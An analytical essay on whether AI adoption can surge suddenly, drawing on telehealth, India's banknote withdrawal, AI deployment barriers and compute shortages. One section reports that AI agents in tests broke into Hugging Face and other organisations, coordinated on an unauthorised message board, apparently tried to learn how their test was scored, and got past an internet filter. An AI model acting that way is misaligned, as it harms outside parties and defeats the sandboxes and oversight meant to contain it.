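Armed forces face a harsher version of the two-firm game, because falling behind could mean losing a war and neither side can easily check whether the other is holding back. In August 2023 the US defence department announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and vessels within 18 to 24 months. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, said the aim was to overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. By the August 2025 deadline the programme had reportedly delivered hundreds of systems rather than thousands. The department had money and urgency because of the rivalry, but it still had to find manufacturers, test the systems and make them work together.

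## Can a crisis or a change of rules open the way overnight?

A crisis can raise the use of a technology within days if the technology already works and only a rule, a payment system or a habit is holding it back. American doctors already had video calls when Covid-19 arrived in March 2020, whereas the Pentagon had to find someone to build its drones. An emergency can change what people are allowed to do or make their usual way of doing it impossible. The pandemic did both to medical appointments. India's sudden withdrawal of banknotes in November 2016 mainly stopped people from paying in shops the usual way.

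### Telehealth in 2020

Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, began paying for remote appointments, or telehealth, in 2001. Patients generally had to be in a rural area or one short of health professionals, and had to go to a clinic or hospital for the call. ASPE's *Medicare Beneficiary Use of Telehealth Visits* (2020) describes how the government lifted these limits for the length of the Covid-19 emergency. From 6 March 2020, Medicare paid for remote appointments with patients in their own homes. It also began to cover more services, more kinds of practitioner and ordinary phone calls. The health department said it would relax enforcement of its privacy rules for video calls.

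| Period | Visits counted | Share by telehealth |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | Medicare primary care | 0.1% |
| April 2020 | Medicare primary care | 43.5% |
| May 2020 | Medicare primary care | 30% |
| By 2025 | Medicare outpatient visits | about 5% |

The first three figures come from ASPE, the health department's policy office. The last comes from *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities at Risk with Government Shutdown* (Mehrotra, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), which puts the early peak for outpatient visits at over 40%.

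Telehealth's April share overstates the surge a little, because patients were also cancelling ordinary appointments. Telehealth rose from about 2,000 primary care visits a week in February to 1.28 million in April, which would have been about 27% of all visits if the total had stayed at February's level. Some cities were also evidently readier to switch than others, since the severity of the epidemic doesn't explain the differences in uptake. San Francisco had 3.7 Covid hospitalisations per thousand Medicare patients and New York had 59.5, but telehealth's share was slightly higher in San Francisco, at 60% against 57%.

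Congress kept most of the waivers in force until September 2025, so a change of rules can't explain why telehealth's share fell by almost nine tenths from its peak. Most of the peak must have come from the danger of meeting in person. Once that danger receded, patients and doctors mostly went back to office visits.

Still, telehealth use settled far above its pre-pandemic level. The *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, counts patients instead of visits. The share who had at least one remote appointment during the year fell from 48% in 2020 to 25% in 2023 and 23% in 2025. Many people evidently kept using telehealth for occasional appointments.

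Telehealth lasted best in mental health care, where appointments are mostly conversation. In 2020 it made up a third of Medicare visits to behavioural health specialists but only 8% of visits to primary care providers, according to AHA's *HHS reports 52.7 million Medicare telehealth visits during pandemic* (2021). Health Capital's *Telehealth Utilization Stabilizes as Legislative Uncertainty Persists* puts telehealth at over 26% of mental health appointments in October 2025, compared with just under 6% of all appointments.

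Congress made Medicare's telehealth waivers for mental health permanent but has extended most of the others only temporarily. It moved their deadline from the end of 2024 to March 2025 and then to 30 September 2025, when they lapsed during a government shutdown. ACP, an American physicians' association, says Congress restored them on 12 November and authorised payment for appointments held during the lapse. A February 2026 law extended them to 31 December 2027, according to McGuireWoods' *Understanding Congress’ Latest Extension of Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities*.

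The lapse was an accidental test of how much the remaining use depends on the rules. Mehrotra and colleagues found that in the first 17 days, telehealth's share of visits fell by 24% among patients in traditional Medicare and by 13% among those in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that have more freedom to cover telehealth. They attribute the fall to doctors' uncertainty about whether Medicare would pay them later. Doctors who carried on presumably expected Congress to restore the waivers, so ending them permanently would probably have cut use much further.

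### India's banknotes

At 8:15 pm on 8 November 2016, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced that the 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. These notes made up 86.4% of the value of cash in circulation. People could deposit them in a bank until 30 December. But the central bank had printed few replacements in advance, to keep the plan secret, and it limited withdrawals. Cash in circulation fell by almost half in November, though people could still spend their deposits electronically. By February 2017 cash was essentially back to normal.

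Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti (2023), in *Shocks and Technology Adoption*, studied how the cash shortage affected India's largest mobile wallet, an app that moves money from a customer's bank account to a shop's. A shop needed only a phone and a bank account, and small shops paid no fees. The number of transactions rose by more than 150% in the first week and roughly doubled every week for a month. Growth slowed when cash returned, but use didn't fall back.

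A national before-and-after comparison can't show that the cash shortage caused this, because the government was also promoting electronic payment. Crouzet and colleagues therefore compared 512 districts that ran short of cash to different degrees. New notes reached the public through "chest banks", bank branches that had stored and distributed currency for decades. Where chest banks held a small share of local deposits, people waited longer for new notes. If $E_d$ is a district's exposure to the shortage, measured as the share of deposits held by other banks, the comparison is

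$$\log y_{dt}=\alpha_d+\alpha_t+\delta\,(E_d\times\text{After}_t)+\text{controls},$$

where $y_{dt}$ is use of the wallet in district $d$ in month $t$. The term $\alpha_d$ removes lasting differences between districts, and $\alpha_t$ removes anything that affected the whole country in a given month, such as a government campaign. What remains, $\delta$, is the extra growth in the districts that had less cash.

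Districts with exposure to the cash shortage one standard deviation higher had a 55% larger rise in the value of wallet payments and a 20% larger rise in the number of shops using the wallet. These districts had not been growing faster beforehand. Household spending in them fell during the shortage, so a local boom can't explain the result. The gap remained in spring 2017, and new shops were still joining faster in the harder-hit districts months after the cash machines were full again.

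Crouzet and colleagues explain this persistence by the value of a payment system that others use. In their model a shop earns $M$ if it deals in cash and $M^e+CX$ if it uses the wallet, where $X$ is the share of shops already using it. They set $M$ at 1 in normal times and estimate $M^e$ at 0.974 and $C$ at 0.062. With hardly any other users, cash is slightly better. The shortage cut the return to cash by an estimated 21.5%, to 0.785, which made the wallet better even for a shop that was alone in using it. When cash recovered, a shop that looked only at the present would keep the wallet if

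$$0.974+0.062X>1,$$

which means if more than about 42% of shops were using it. Shops in the full model also look ahead, so they may join earlier if they expect others to follow. Crouzet and colleagues estimate that adoption would have been 45% lower if other shops' use had made no difference.

The model implies that the same shock should increase use more where the wallet already had users. Crouzet and colleagues tested this by comparing districts within the same state at different distances from the cities where the wallet was popular before November. For every additional 50 kilometres, the rise in payments was 19% smaller. Distance didn't predict the spread of mobile phones or online loans, which suggests that the pattern wasn't simply due to richer or more technically minded districts lying closer to those cities.

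Learning about the app mattered less. Shops that had used it before the crisis had little left to learn, yet their transactions doubled between October 2016 and May 2017. Indians who already had debit cards also used them much more during the shortage, but the number of cards didn't jump. To accept cards, a shop had to buy a terminal and pay fees, and a two-month emergency left little time for that.

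Yadav and Das (2024), in *Digital payments in India*, found insufficient evidence that the withdrawal of banknotes had caused a lasting rise in the value of digital payments relative to the money supply. Small shops could still have taken many times more wallet payments, because large bank transfers make up most of that value. Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Digital Payments and Consumption*, did find that individual consumers switched. For every 10 percentage points more that people had relied on cash beforehand, their use of digital payments rose by 3.38 points.

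### What decides whether use lasts

After each emergency ended, the old method came back. Telehealth lost most of its new users because in-person appointments were often better, and one patient's use of video calls does little to make them more useful to other patients. The wallet kept its users because each new shop that accepted it had made it more useful to everyone else who used it.

Most uses of AI today are closer to telehealth. A lawyer's drafting tool, for example, doesn't work better when other firms have one too. If the precedent holds, I expect that after an emergency people will keep using AI for the tasks it does at least as well as the earlier method, and go back to that method for many of the others.

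AI agents that place orders or settle claims with other firms' agents would be more like the wallet, since they only work if the other firm has one too. Firms that are only waiting for others to go first could also keep using AI after a temporary push ends, as in Granovetter's crowd.

The length of the emergency also matters. Crouzet and colleagues calculate that a cash shortage half as severe but twice as persistent would have raised long-run adoption by about 20% and spread it more evenly between districts. A short shock mostly increases adoption in places that already have a core of users.

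### New permissions for AI

Utah has gone furthest in letting AI do work that the law reserves for professionals. In January 2026 it announced a pilot in which a system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that doctors review the AI's output for the first 250 patients. In a second phase, they would check only 10% of cases.

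The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. Doctors thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew, or about 9% of all cases. The sample was small, and the doctors worked with Doctronic. One of the company's founders called repeat use "off the charts" but gave no number.

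The pilot has widened what the law allows, but there is little sign of a surge in use. As long as a doctor reviews every renewal, the system saves doctors little time. Utah could also narrow or withdraw the permission. The state's medical licensing board, which learned of the pilot only after it had begun, called in April for its immediate suspension. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make the pilot conditional on access to patients' health records.

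Utah granted the exemption through a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that relaxes particular rules for approved companies for a limited time. Hooper Lundy, a law firm, lists similar schemes in Texas, Arizona and Delaware. It also describes a federal bill, introduced in September 2025, that would let AI developers apply for waivers lasting up to ten years. Sandboxes admit companies one at a time, so they are a slow way to bring unused capability into use, whereas Medicare's waiver covered doctors and patients across the country at once.

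The European Union changed its rules for everyone by postponing requirements that had not yet begun. A law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month. Firms were already allowed to use such systems, so the delay put off an expected compliance cost but gave them no new permission. No measured rise in use has followed. Use might rise shortly before the new deadline, because the AI Act largely exempts systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly.

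War has produced a clearer rise in use, because it made an old method fail. In Ukraine, jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but software can steer the drone over the last stretch to its target without that link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in March 2025 that such software raised the success rate of strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. But Ukraine bought only about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of nearly two million drones.

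### When a crisis closes doors

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April.

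Both companies then restricted their own work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic halted external cyber-security tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

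These decisions delayed new capability, and a shelved model adds to what goes unused. But the decisions didn't stop people using what was already on sale. Use of ChatGPT and Codex kept growing, and so did Anthropic's revenue.

A regulator can shut down use much faster. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year. California blamed Cruise, including for what it had told investigators, and left the rest of the industry alone, so Waymo kept its permits and continued to grow. An accident that regulators traced to a fault common to every system would have reduced use much more.

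Rules tend to loosen when a technology helps people avoid a danger and tighten when the technology causes it. Video calls kept patients away from infection, and the wallet let shops trade without cash, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were the danger. A serious cyberattack carried out with AI would create pressure both to loosen and to tighten the rules, because defenders would want the same capabilities that had caused the damage. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September already reflected that conflict. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of approved testers can use its full cyber capabilities.

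## Could capable AI remove the barriers to its own use?

Even without an emergency or a new law, a capable enough AI agent might remove some of the barriers to its own use by connecting a firm's old software, cleaning its records and training its staff. The need for such work slowed the spread of earlier technologies, including electricity and computers. If AI could do this work, their history would be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread.

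### The remote-worker argument

Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, compares GPT-4 to a clever employee five minutes into a new job, who hasn't yet read the company's documents or talked to the team. He argues that three improvements would turn such a model into a "drop-in remote worker". It would need to learn about the company as a new employee does, work on one problem for much longer, and use a computer to join calls, send emails and work in the same programs as its colleagues. He estimates that models in 2024 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought at 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, a 40-hour week is 240,000 tokens.

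Firms have to build infrastructure and change their workflows to get much value from less capable AI systems. An AI that could do the job of a remote employee would need far less of this, since firms already know how to give a new colleague a login, a manager and a list of tasks. Aschenbrenner thinks such AI workers may arrive before firms have finished integrating the earlier systems, which would make the jump in economic value "somewhat discontinuous", an effect he calls a sonic boom.

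Suppose a firm needs three years to rebuild its processes around today's AI, but AI remote workers will go on sale in two years and take three months to deploy. The firm could have them working after 27 months, nine months before the rebuild was due to finish. A rival that had never started rebuilding could catch up by deploying them at the same time. If AI remote workers were six years away, most firms would already have integrated the earlier systems, and the jump in AI use would be smaller.

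Aschenbrenner expected an AI remote worker to need a model somewhat better than GPT-4, but possibly not much better, because he thought simple limitations were holding models back. He cited METR's tests of agents, in which GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of tasks before further training, 20% as released, and nearly 40% with later training, tools and scaffolds.

The argument also assumes that most of the work of adopting AI can be done at a computer, and that firms will give an agent the access and authority they would give an employee. Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation or social choices could slow adoption in medicine and law, and that robotics may take longer. His wider forecast of very rapid AI progress doesn't depend on adoption by ordinary firms, only on AI companies using agents for their own research.

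### The case for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's economic effects will take decades even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained little until they learned by experiment to redesign their buildings around production lines, give workers more autonomy, and change how they hired and trained people.

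An AI remote worker could avoid some of that delay because it would fit into an existing job. If it cost less than an employee, the firm would save money immediately. But electric motors also fitted into existing factories, and the largest gains came only after firms redesigned those factories. Use of AI remote workers could therefore surge years before firms learned to organise around them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that safety limits how fast AI can learn from practice. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because developers couldn't safely put many more cars on the road until the software had improved. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about people, such as estimating the risk of crime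 or child abuse. Most still relied on simple, decades-old techniques, partly because complex models are harder to test.

Much of a firm's knowledge has never been written down, so an agent can't learn it just by reading the firm's files and may have to learn it separately in each organisation. Privacy rules and commercial secrecy also limit how far an AI company can use lessons from one customer to help another.

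Part of this case depends on how capable AI is now. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that Narayanan and Kapoor consider current systems unready for a dramatic impact, which leaves open how quickly those systems will improve. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that gradual early effects wouldn't show that AI resembles past technologies, but also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

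*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* is a review by the research organisation RAND, drafted mostly by language models under researchers' direction. It presents the cases for rapid and slow diffusion without choosing between them. People who expect rapid diffusion think highly capable systems could adapt to each organisation and solve their own deployment problems, while competition pushes firms to adopt them. People who expect slow diffusion point to regulatory approval, liability, organisational change, infrastructure and opposition from workers or the public. The review finds the evidence mixed. Uptake has been fast by historical standards, which is consistent with low barriers, but the lack of large economic effects could mean either that integration is slow or that the gains haven't arrived yet.

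### Which barriers an agent could remove

Both sides accept that some barriers will fall faster than others. Costa identifies six points where corporate AI projects get stuck: data, identity and access, security and compliance, governance, change management, and cost. Most require technical work that an agent could do, but also decisions or cooperation that it can't supply alone.

| Barrier | What an agent could do | What would still depend on others |
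|---|---|---|
| Scattered or faulty data | Find, match and correct records | Permission to use the data, and a ruling when the records conflict |
| Old software | Connect it to new systems or rewrite it | The supplier's cooperation, and a decision to switch over |
| Missing documentation | Write up procedures from files and messages | Staff who will explain what nobody wrote down |
| Untrained staff | Tutor each employee | Employees' willingness to change how they work |
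| Access and security | Set up accounts and look for weaknesses | A decision about what the agent may see and do |
| Legal responsibility | Keep records and draft applications | Someone who answers for errors, and a regulator's approval |
| Physical plant | Produce designs and orders | Construction and installation |

Costa says assembling clean, well-organised data often takes more effort than any other part of a project. An agent that did this well would remove a major barrier. But employees may be reluctant to explain their work to a system that could replace them.

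Access could become a bigger problem as agents become more capable. An agent doing a remote worker's job may need email, customer records and authority to spend money, while a chatbot that drafts letters needs little access. Firms have had more reason to hesitate before granting such access since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Legal responsibility can also take time to settle, however good the model is, as with the doctors' reviews in Utah's prescription pilot.

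### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

The best-documented case of AI removing a technical barrier is the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Zig leaves programmers to manage much of a program's memory themselves, and their mistakes caused crashes and memory leaks in Bun. Rust catches many such mistakes before the program runs.

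In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate 535,496 lines of code in 11 days in May 2026. He had created Bun and knew it well. He estimated that translating it by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, during which other improvements would have stopped, and said he would never have done it that way.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. He tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. For the full translation, he ran 64 agents in parallel. After one agent translated a file, two others looked for errors and another applied the corrections.

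The first full attempt went wrong within about two minutes because the agents were undoing each other's work. Sumner had Claude change their instructions. When the agents had translated everything, none of it ran. They had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors before working through the failed tests. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading their output. When he found a problem, he usually corrected the process that had produced it and let the agents fix the code.

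The tokens for rewriting Bun in Rust would have cost \$165,000 at list prices, according to Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. That is about a year's base salary for one engineer at a mid-tier American company.

Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so it benefits from an account that makes Claude look good. Sumner says Claude Code has run on the new version of Bun since 17 June. There is also independent evidence that the new version is in use, because Willison found the version number of an unreleased Bun in his own copy of Claude Code. This doesn't show how reliable the new code will be over time or how easy it will be to maintain.

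### Why Bun was a favourable case

The agents could tell whether they had succeeded. Bun's test suite makes about a million separate checks, and it worked on both versions because it was written in a third language, TypeScript. The old program also defined what the new one should do. Gergely argues that repeating the feat would take an equally robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well and is willing to spend heavily on tokens without knowing how well the attempt will work.

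Suppose a manufacturer wants to replace a 20-year-old invoicing system that has no tests. Two clerks know that one large customer gets a discount the system doesn't record, and they correct that customer's invoices by hand. An agent could write tests based on the old system's behaviour, and the new system could pass all of them and still overcharge that customer.

Sumner also needed little permission from others. The same company owned the code, supplied the AI and made Claude Code, the first major product to use the result. Even so, Claude Code took about five weeks to switch to the new version after the translation was finished. Bun's latest regular release was still the old version on 19 July, two months after the translation.

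Fast technical work may therefore shorten a whole AI project much less than the Bun case suggests. If a project takes time $T$, agents can do a share $f$ of it, and they do that share $k$ times faster, the new time is

$$T'=T\left(1-f+\frac{f}{k}\right),$$

assuming the steps happen one after another. Sumner's estimate of a year against 11 days gives a $k$ of about 33. The table applies this to a two-year project.

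| Share agents can do | Time if agents are 33 times faster | Time if agents are instant |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17 months | 17 months |
| 60% | 10 months | 10 months |
| 90% | 3 months | 2 months |

Once agents are this fast, the share of the project they can do matters far more than further gains in speed. Much of Aschenbrenner's disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about that share. A surge in use is most plausible among firms that already have permission, willing staff and good tests, and are held up mainly by old software.

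### Evidence that would favour each side

The RAND review warns that the dispute may be hard to settle gradually. Neither slow adoption today nor fast sign-ups would settle it, because one side's claim is about much more capable systems and the other's is about deep changes in how firms work.

Narayanan would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, according to a commenter in *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenClaw, an agent that people instruct through messaging apps, could be such an assistant, but its popularity with developers doesn't show that it works for ordinary users without expert help.

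A better test would be to measure how long comparable firms take to go from buying an AI system to using it fully, and whether that time falls with each new generation of models. Researchers would need to define full use in advance, for example as the system handling 80% of the cases the firm bought it for.

Suppose firms take 18 months to adopt AI with today's models, and each new generation makes the technical work three times faster. If nine of those months depend on people, adoption will take 12 months with the next generation and 10 with the one after. If only one month depends on people, it will take about seven months and then three. Adoption times would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view if they levelled off well above zero, and Aschenbrenner's if they kept falling steeply.

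Later buyers can also copy earlier ones, which would shorten the process even if the models stayed the same. A fairer test would compare similar firms that start in the same year, some with a new model and some with an older one. Researchers should also measure the time directly instead of asking people how much time they saved. The RAND review cites a METR trial of early-2025 coding tools in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

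Another useful sign would be the number of people needed to install an agent. If agents start to do the work of technical experts like those the US defence department sends to its units, each new customer should need fewer experts, even in organisations with old software and poor records.

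## Are there enough chips and money to serve a sudden surge?

An agent that could install itself in a thousand firms overnight would still need chips to run on. Ordinary software costs its maker almost nothing to copy and runs on the buyer's computer, but a large language model usually runs in the provider's data centre, which must do new calculations for every token the model reads or writes. Each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter in use, so a model using 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion operations per token.

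Agents need far more tokens than chat does. A chatbot question and its answer might take 1,000 tokens, while the 20-step coding job described earlier takes 420,000. Most of those tokens are repeated text, which providers can avoid reprocessing by storing their earlier work (caching), but the 40,000 new tokens alone are 40 times as many as the chat exchange takes.

If 100 million people started asking a chatbot ten such questions a day, they would add a trillion tokens a day. If ten million people each gave an agent ten coding jobs a day, they would add 42 trillion, or 4 trillion counting only new text. OpenAI's API was handling 15 billion tokens a minute in late March 2026, according to *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. That is about 22 trillion a day. Existing data centres might therefore have room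 for a surge in chat even when they could not serve a much smaller number of new agent users.

### Limits, delays and higher prices

The most visible sign of a shortage is a usage limit. When demand for image generation surged in March 2025, Altman said OpenAI's chips were "melting", and the company temporarily limited requests. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic announced that subscribers and free users would use up their five-hour allowances faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time (TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* reproduces the post). GitHub and the coding company Windsurf also added limits that spring.

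Service can also get slower, sometimes quite suddenly. In the simplest model of a queue, with one server and requests arriving at random, the average time to complete a request is

$$T=\frac{S}{1-u},$$

where $S$ is the time it takes when nobody else is waiting and $u$ is the share of time the server is busy. A request takes twice as long as $S$ at 50% use, ten times as long at 90% and a hundred times as long at 99%. Real services spread requests over many machines and cope better until they are nearly full, but then a small rise in demand can cause long delays or failures.

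The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reports that Anthropic's API was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April 2026. That is nearly 23 hours of downtime, compared with 13 minutes at the 99.99% availability typical of established cloud companies. David Hsu, founder of the software company Retool, preferred Anthropic's model but moved to OpenAI because of the outages.

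It is harder to tell whether a shortage has made the answers themselves worse. Claude Code users complained of worse answers in spring 2026, and some suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. Anthropic blamed three engineering mistakes, according to Fortune (2026), but what users saw fits either explanation.

Prices have risen mainly for chips. Most AI companies rent at least some of their graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run AI models. The hourly price of a one-year rental of Nvidia's H100, an older chip, rose from \$1.70 in October 2025 to \$2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The hourly price of the newer Blackwell chips rose 48% in about two months, to \$4.08. CoreWeave, which rents out chips, raised its prices by more than 20% and began asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one.

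Companies that sell AI to the public mostly didn't pass this on. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026), citing Axios, reports that token prices rose in the summer of 2026 but had fallen sharply by November because of cheap open models and the price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. With such close competition, limiting use was a safer way to ration than raising prices.

### How long a tenfold rise would take to meet

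Suppose demand for AI suddenly rises by a factor of $D$ from a level that already uses all the capacity. If serving capacity grows $g$-fold a year, efficiency (the work done per unit of capacity) grows $e$-fold, and demand grows $d$-fold a year after the jump, the time needed to catch up is

$$t=\frac{\ln D}{\ln(ge/d)}.$$

The table shows the result for a tenfold jump. The growth rates are assumptions.

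| Capacity growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Demand after the jump | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | None | Constant | 2.5 years |
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | Constant | 14 months |
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | Doubles each year | 21 months |
| 2.5-fold | None | Doubles each year | Over ten years |

A 2.5-fold yearly rise in capacity looks about right or slightly high. JPMorgan estimates, cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, put shipments of new AI chips at 10.1 million in 2025, 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. Even if we leave out chips shipped before 2025, which makes growth look faster, the number in use would rise only 1.9-fold in 2027. For capacity to rise 2.5-fold, that year's chips would have to be at least 1.7 times as powerful as the average chip already in use. They may well be, but many will be used for training rather than serving users.

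Anthropic's spending on serving customers rose 2.3-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its revenue rose 14-fold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Revenue per dollar of serving cost therefore rose sixfold. Anthropic probably didn't sell the same mix of models at the same prices in both periods, and the shortage limited how much it could spend on serving, so this is weak evidence that efficiency rose well over threefold.

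Anthropic says a task costs about 40% less with Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, than with Opus 5. Two such improvements a year would let the same money buy almost three times as many tasks, though part of this saving came from a price cut.

The weakest assumption is that demand stays constant after the jump. Usage of OpenAI's API rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March, a rate of six- to ninefold growth a year. If demand was already growing that fast, even a 7.5-fold combined rise in capacity and efficiency would leave little or no room for the surge.

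### Memory, power and lead times

More money doesn't quickly buy more capacity. In its filing, Anthropic links its recent revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. By March 2026, customers had booked all the rental capacity due to open until August or September, according to SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis arranges rentals, so it benefits from talk of scarcity, but other price data from that spring also show a shortage.

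A shortage of memory was one of the bottlenecks. In early 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were on course to reach four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost, and some data-centre operators postponed or abandoned projects because the returns no longer justified them, which kept other equipment out of use.

Data centres also need electricity and a connection to the grid. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026), Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia lists both among the main limits on supply. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that on 18 June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users such as data centres. Changing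 those rules could help later projects but would do little for a surge already under way.

Large sellers of computing capacity expected the shortage to last. On earnings calls quoted by Tunguz, Alphabet's Sundar Pichai said his company was still constrained by supply, and Amazon's Andy Jassy said he expected to be short of capacity in both 2026 and 2027. Both executives needed to reassure investors about enormous spending, which gave them a reason to emphasize the shortage.

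### Budgets that ran out

Customers can run out of money before providers run out of chips. In the best-known case, Uber encouraged staff to use AI coding tools and ranked them on leaderboards by usage. Angelo (2026), in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*, reports for Fortune that the company spent its annual budget for these tools in four months. Quartz (2026) also reports this, citing a disclosure by Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, but says the budget was for Claude Code alone. The overspending is well supported, but neither article gives the size of the budget, and it is unclear how much of Uber's AI spending it covered.

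Uber let employees keep using AI. In August, Naga said the company had quadrupled the number of employees using the most advanced AI tools while lowering its cost per token by improving caching, choosing cheaper default settings and showing engineers what they were spending. Rogelberg (2026) points out in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* that Naga didn't say whether total use had gone up or down. In May, Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, had said he couldn't yet link the extra use to more useful features for customers.

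Companies can easily overrun their AI budgets even when the price per token falls, because usage can grow faster than the price drops. The consulting firm Bain found that token costs halved in the year to December 2025 while the number of tokens used rose by 450%, which implies that spending rose to 2.75 times its earlier level.

By late 2026, the firms using AI most were slowing their spending fastest, according to Ara Kharazian, chief economist at the payments company Ramp. Kharazian told Axios that this was partly because cheap models could now do much of the work. A budget cap can therefore slow a surge in spending more than it slows use.

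### Can the AI companies afford to build ahead?

Serving customers now pays for itself at Anthropic. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs. The greater financial risk is capacity for future customers. Anthropic's five largest computing deals with stated amounts would cost an average of \$103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice its annualized revenue in spring 2026. Reuters reported, based on an earlier confidential prospectus, that Anthropic would have to pay about 80% of at least \$518 billion in planned spending even if it didn't use the capacity. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers, though, can leave at any time.

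Anthropic has the money to take that risk, with \$131 billion on hand by thezvi's count. That would cover about 15 months of the five deals with no revenue. Other companies may find it harder to build for a surge that hasn't happened. 世界新聞網's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI struggled with its latest funding round even after lowering the target from \$30 billion to \$20 billion.

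### Who is served first

When capacity is short, it goes first to those who reserved it or pay most. AI companies took large blocks of chips on four- and five-year contracts and renewed their older contracts, which left little for anyone who wanted a few machines at short notice. Companies with their own data centres can also put their own needs first. In June 2026 Google reportedly limited Meta's access to Gemini, which delayed some projects (Curry, 2026, *Google Limits Meta’s Gemini Access as AI Demand Surges*).

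The same ranking applies to individual users. Free users can take up AI fastest, but they are also the easiest to turn away. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Anthropic's peak-hour restriction affected about 7% of users but only around 2% of those on its top plan. OpenAI sells a fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol that runs at up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the price. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* reports that in November 2026 DeepSeek told some free users they had reached a daily limit because its servers were busy.

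### Moving chips from training to serving

AI companies could serve many more customers without waiting for new chips, because they use most of their computing power for other work. At Anthropic, serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of computing costs in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use accounted for at least 66%. Anthropic describes its computing power as one resource shared by all these uses.

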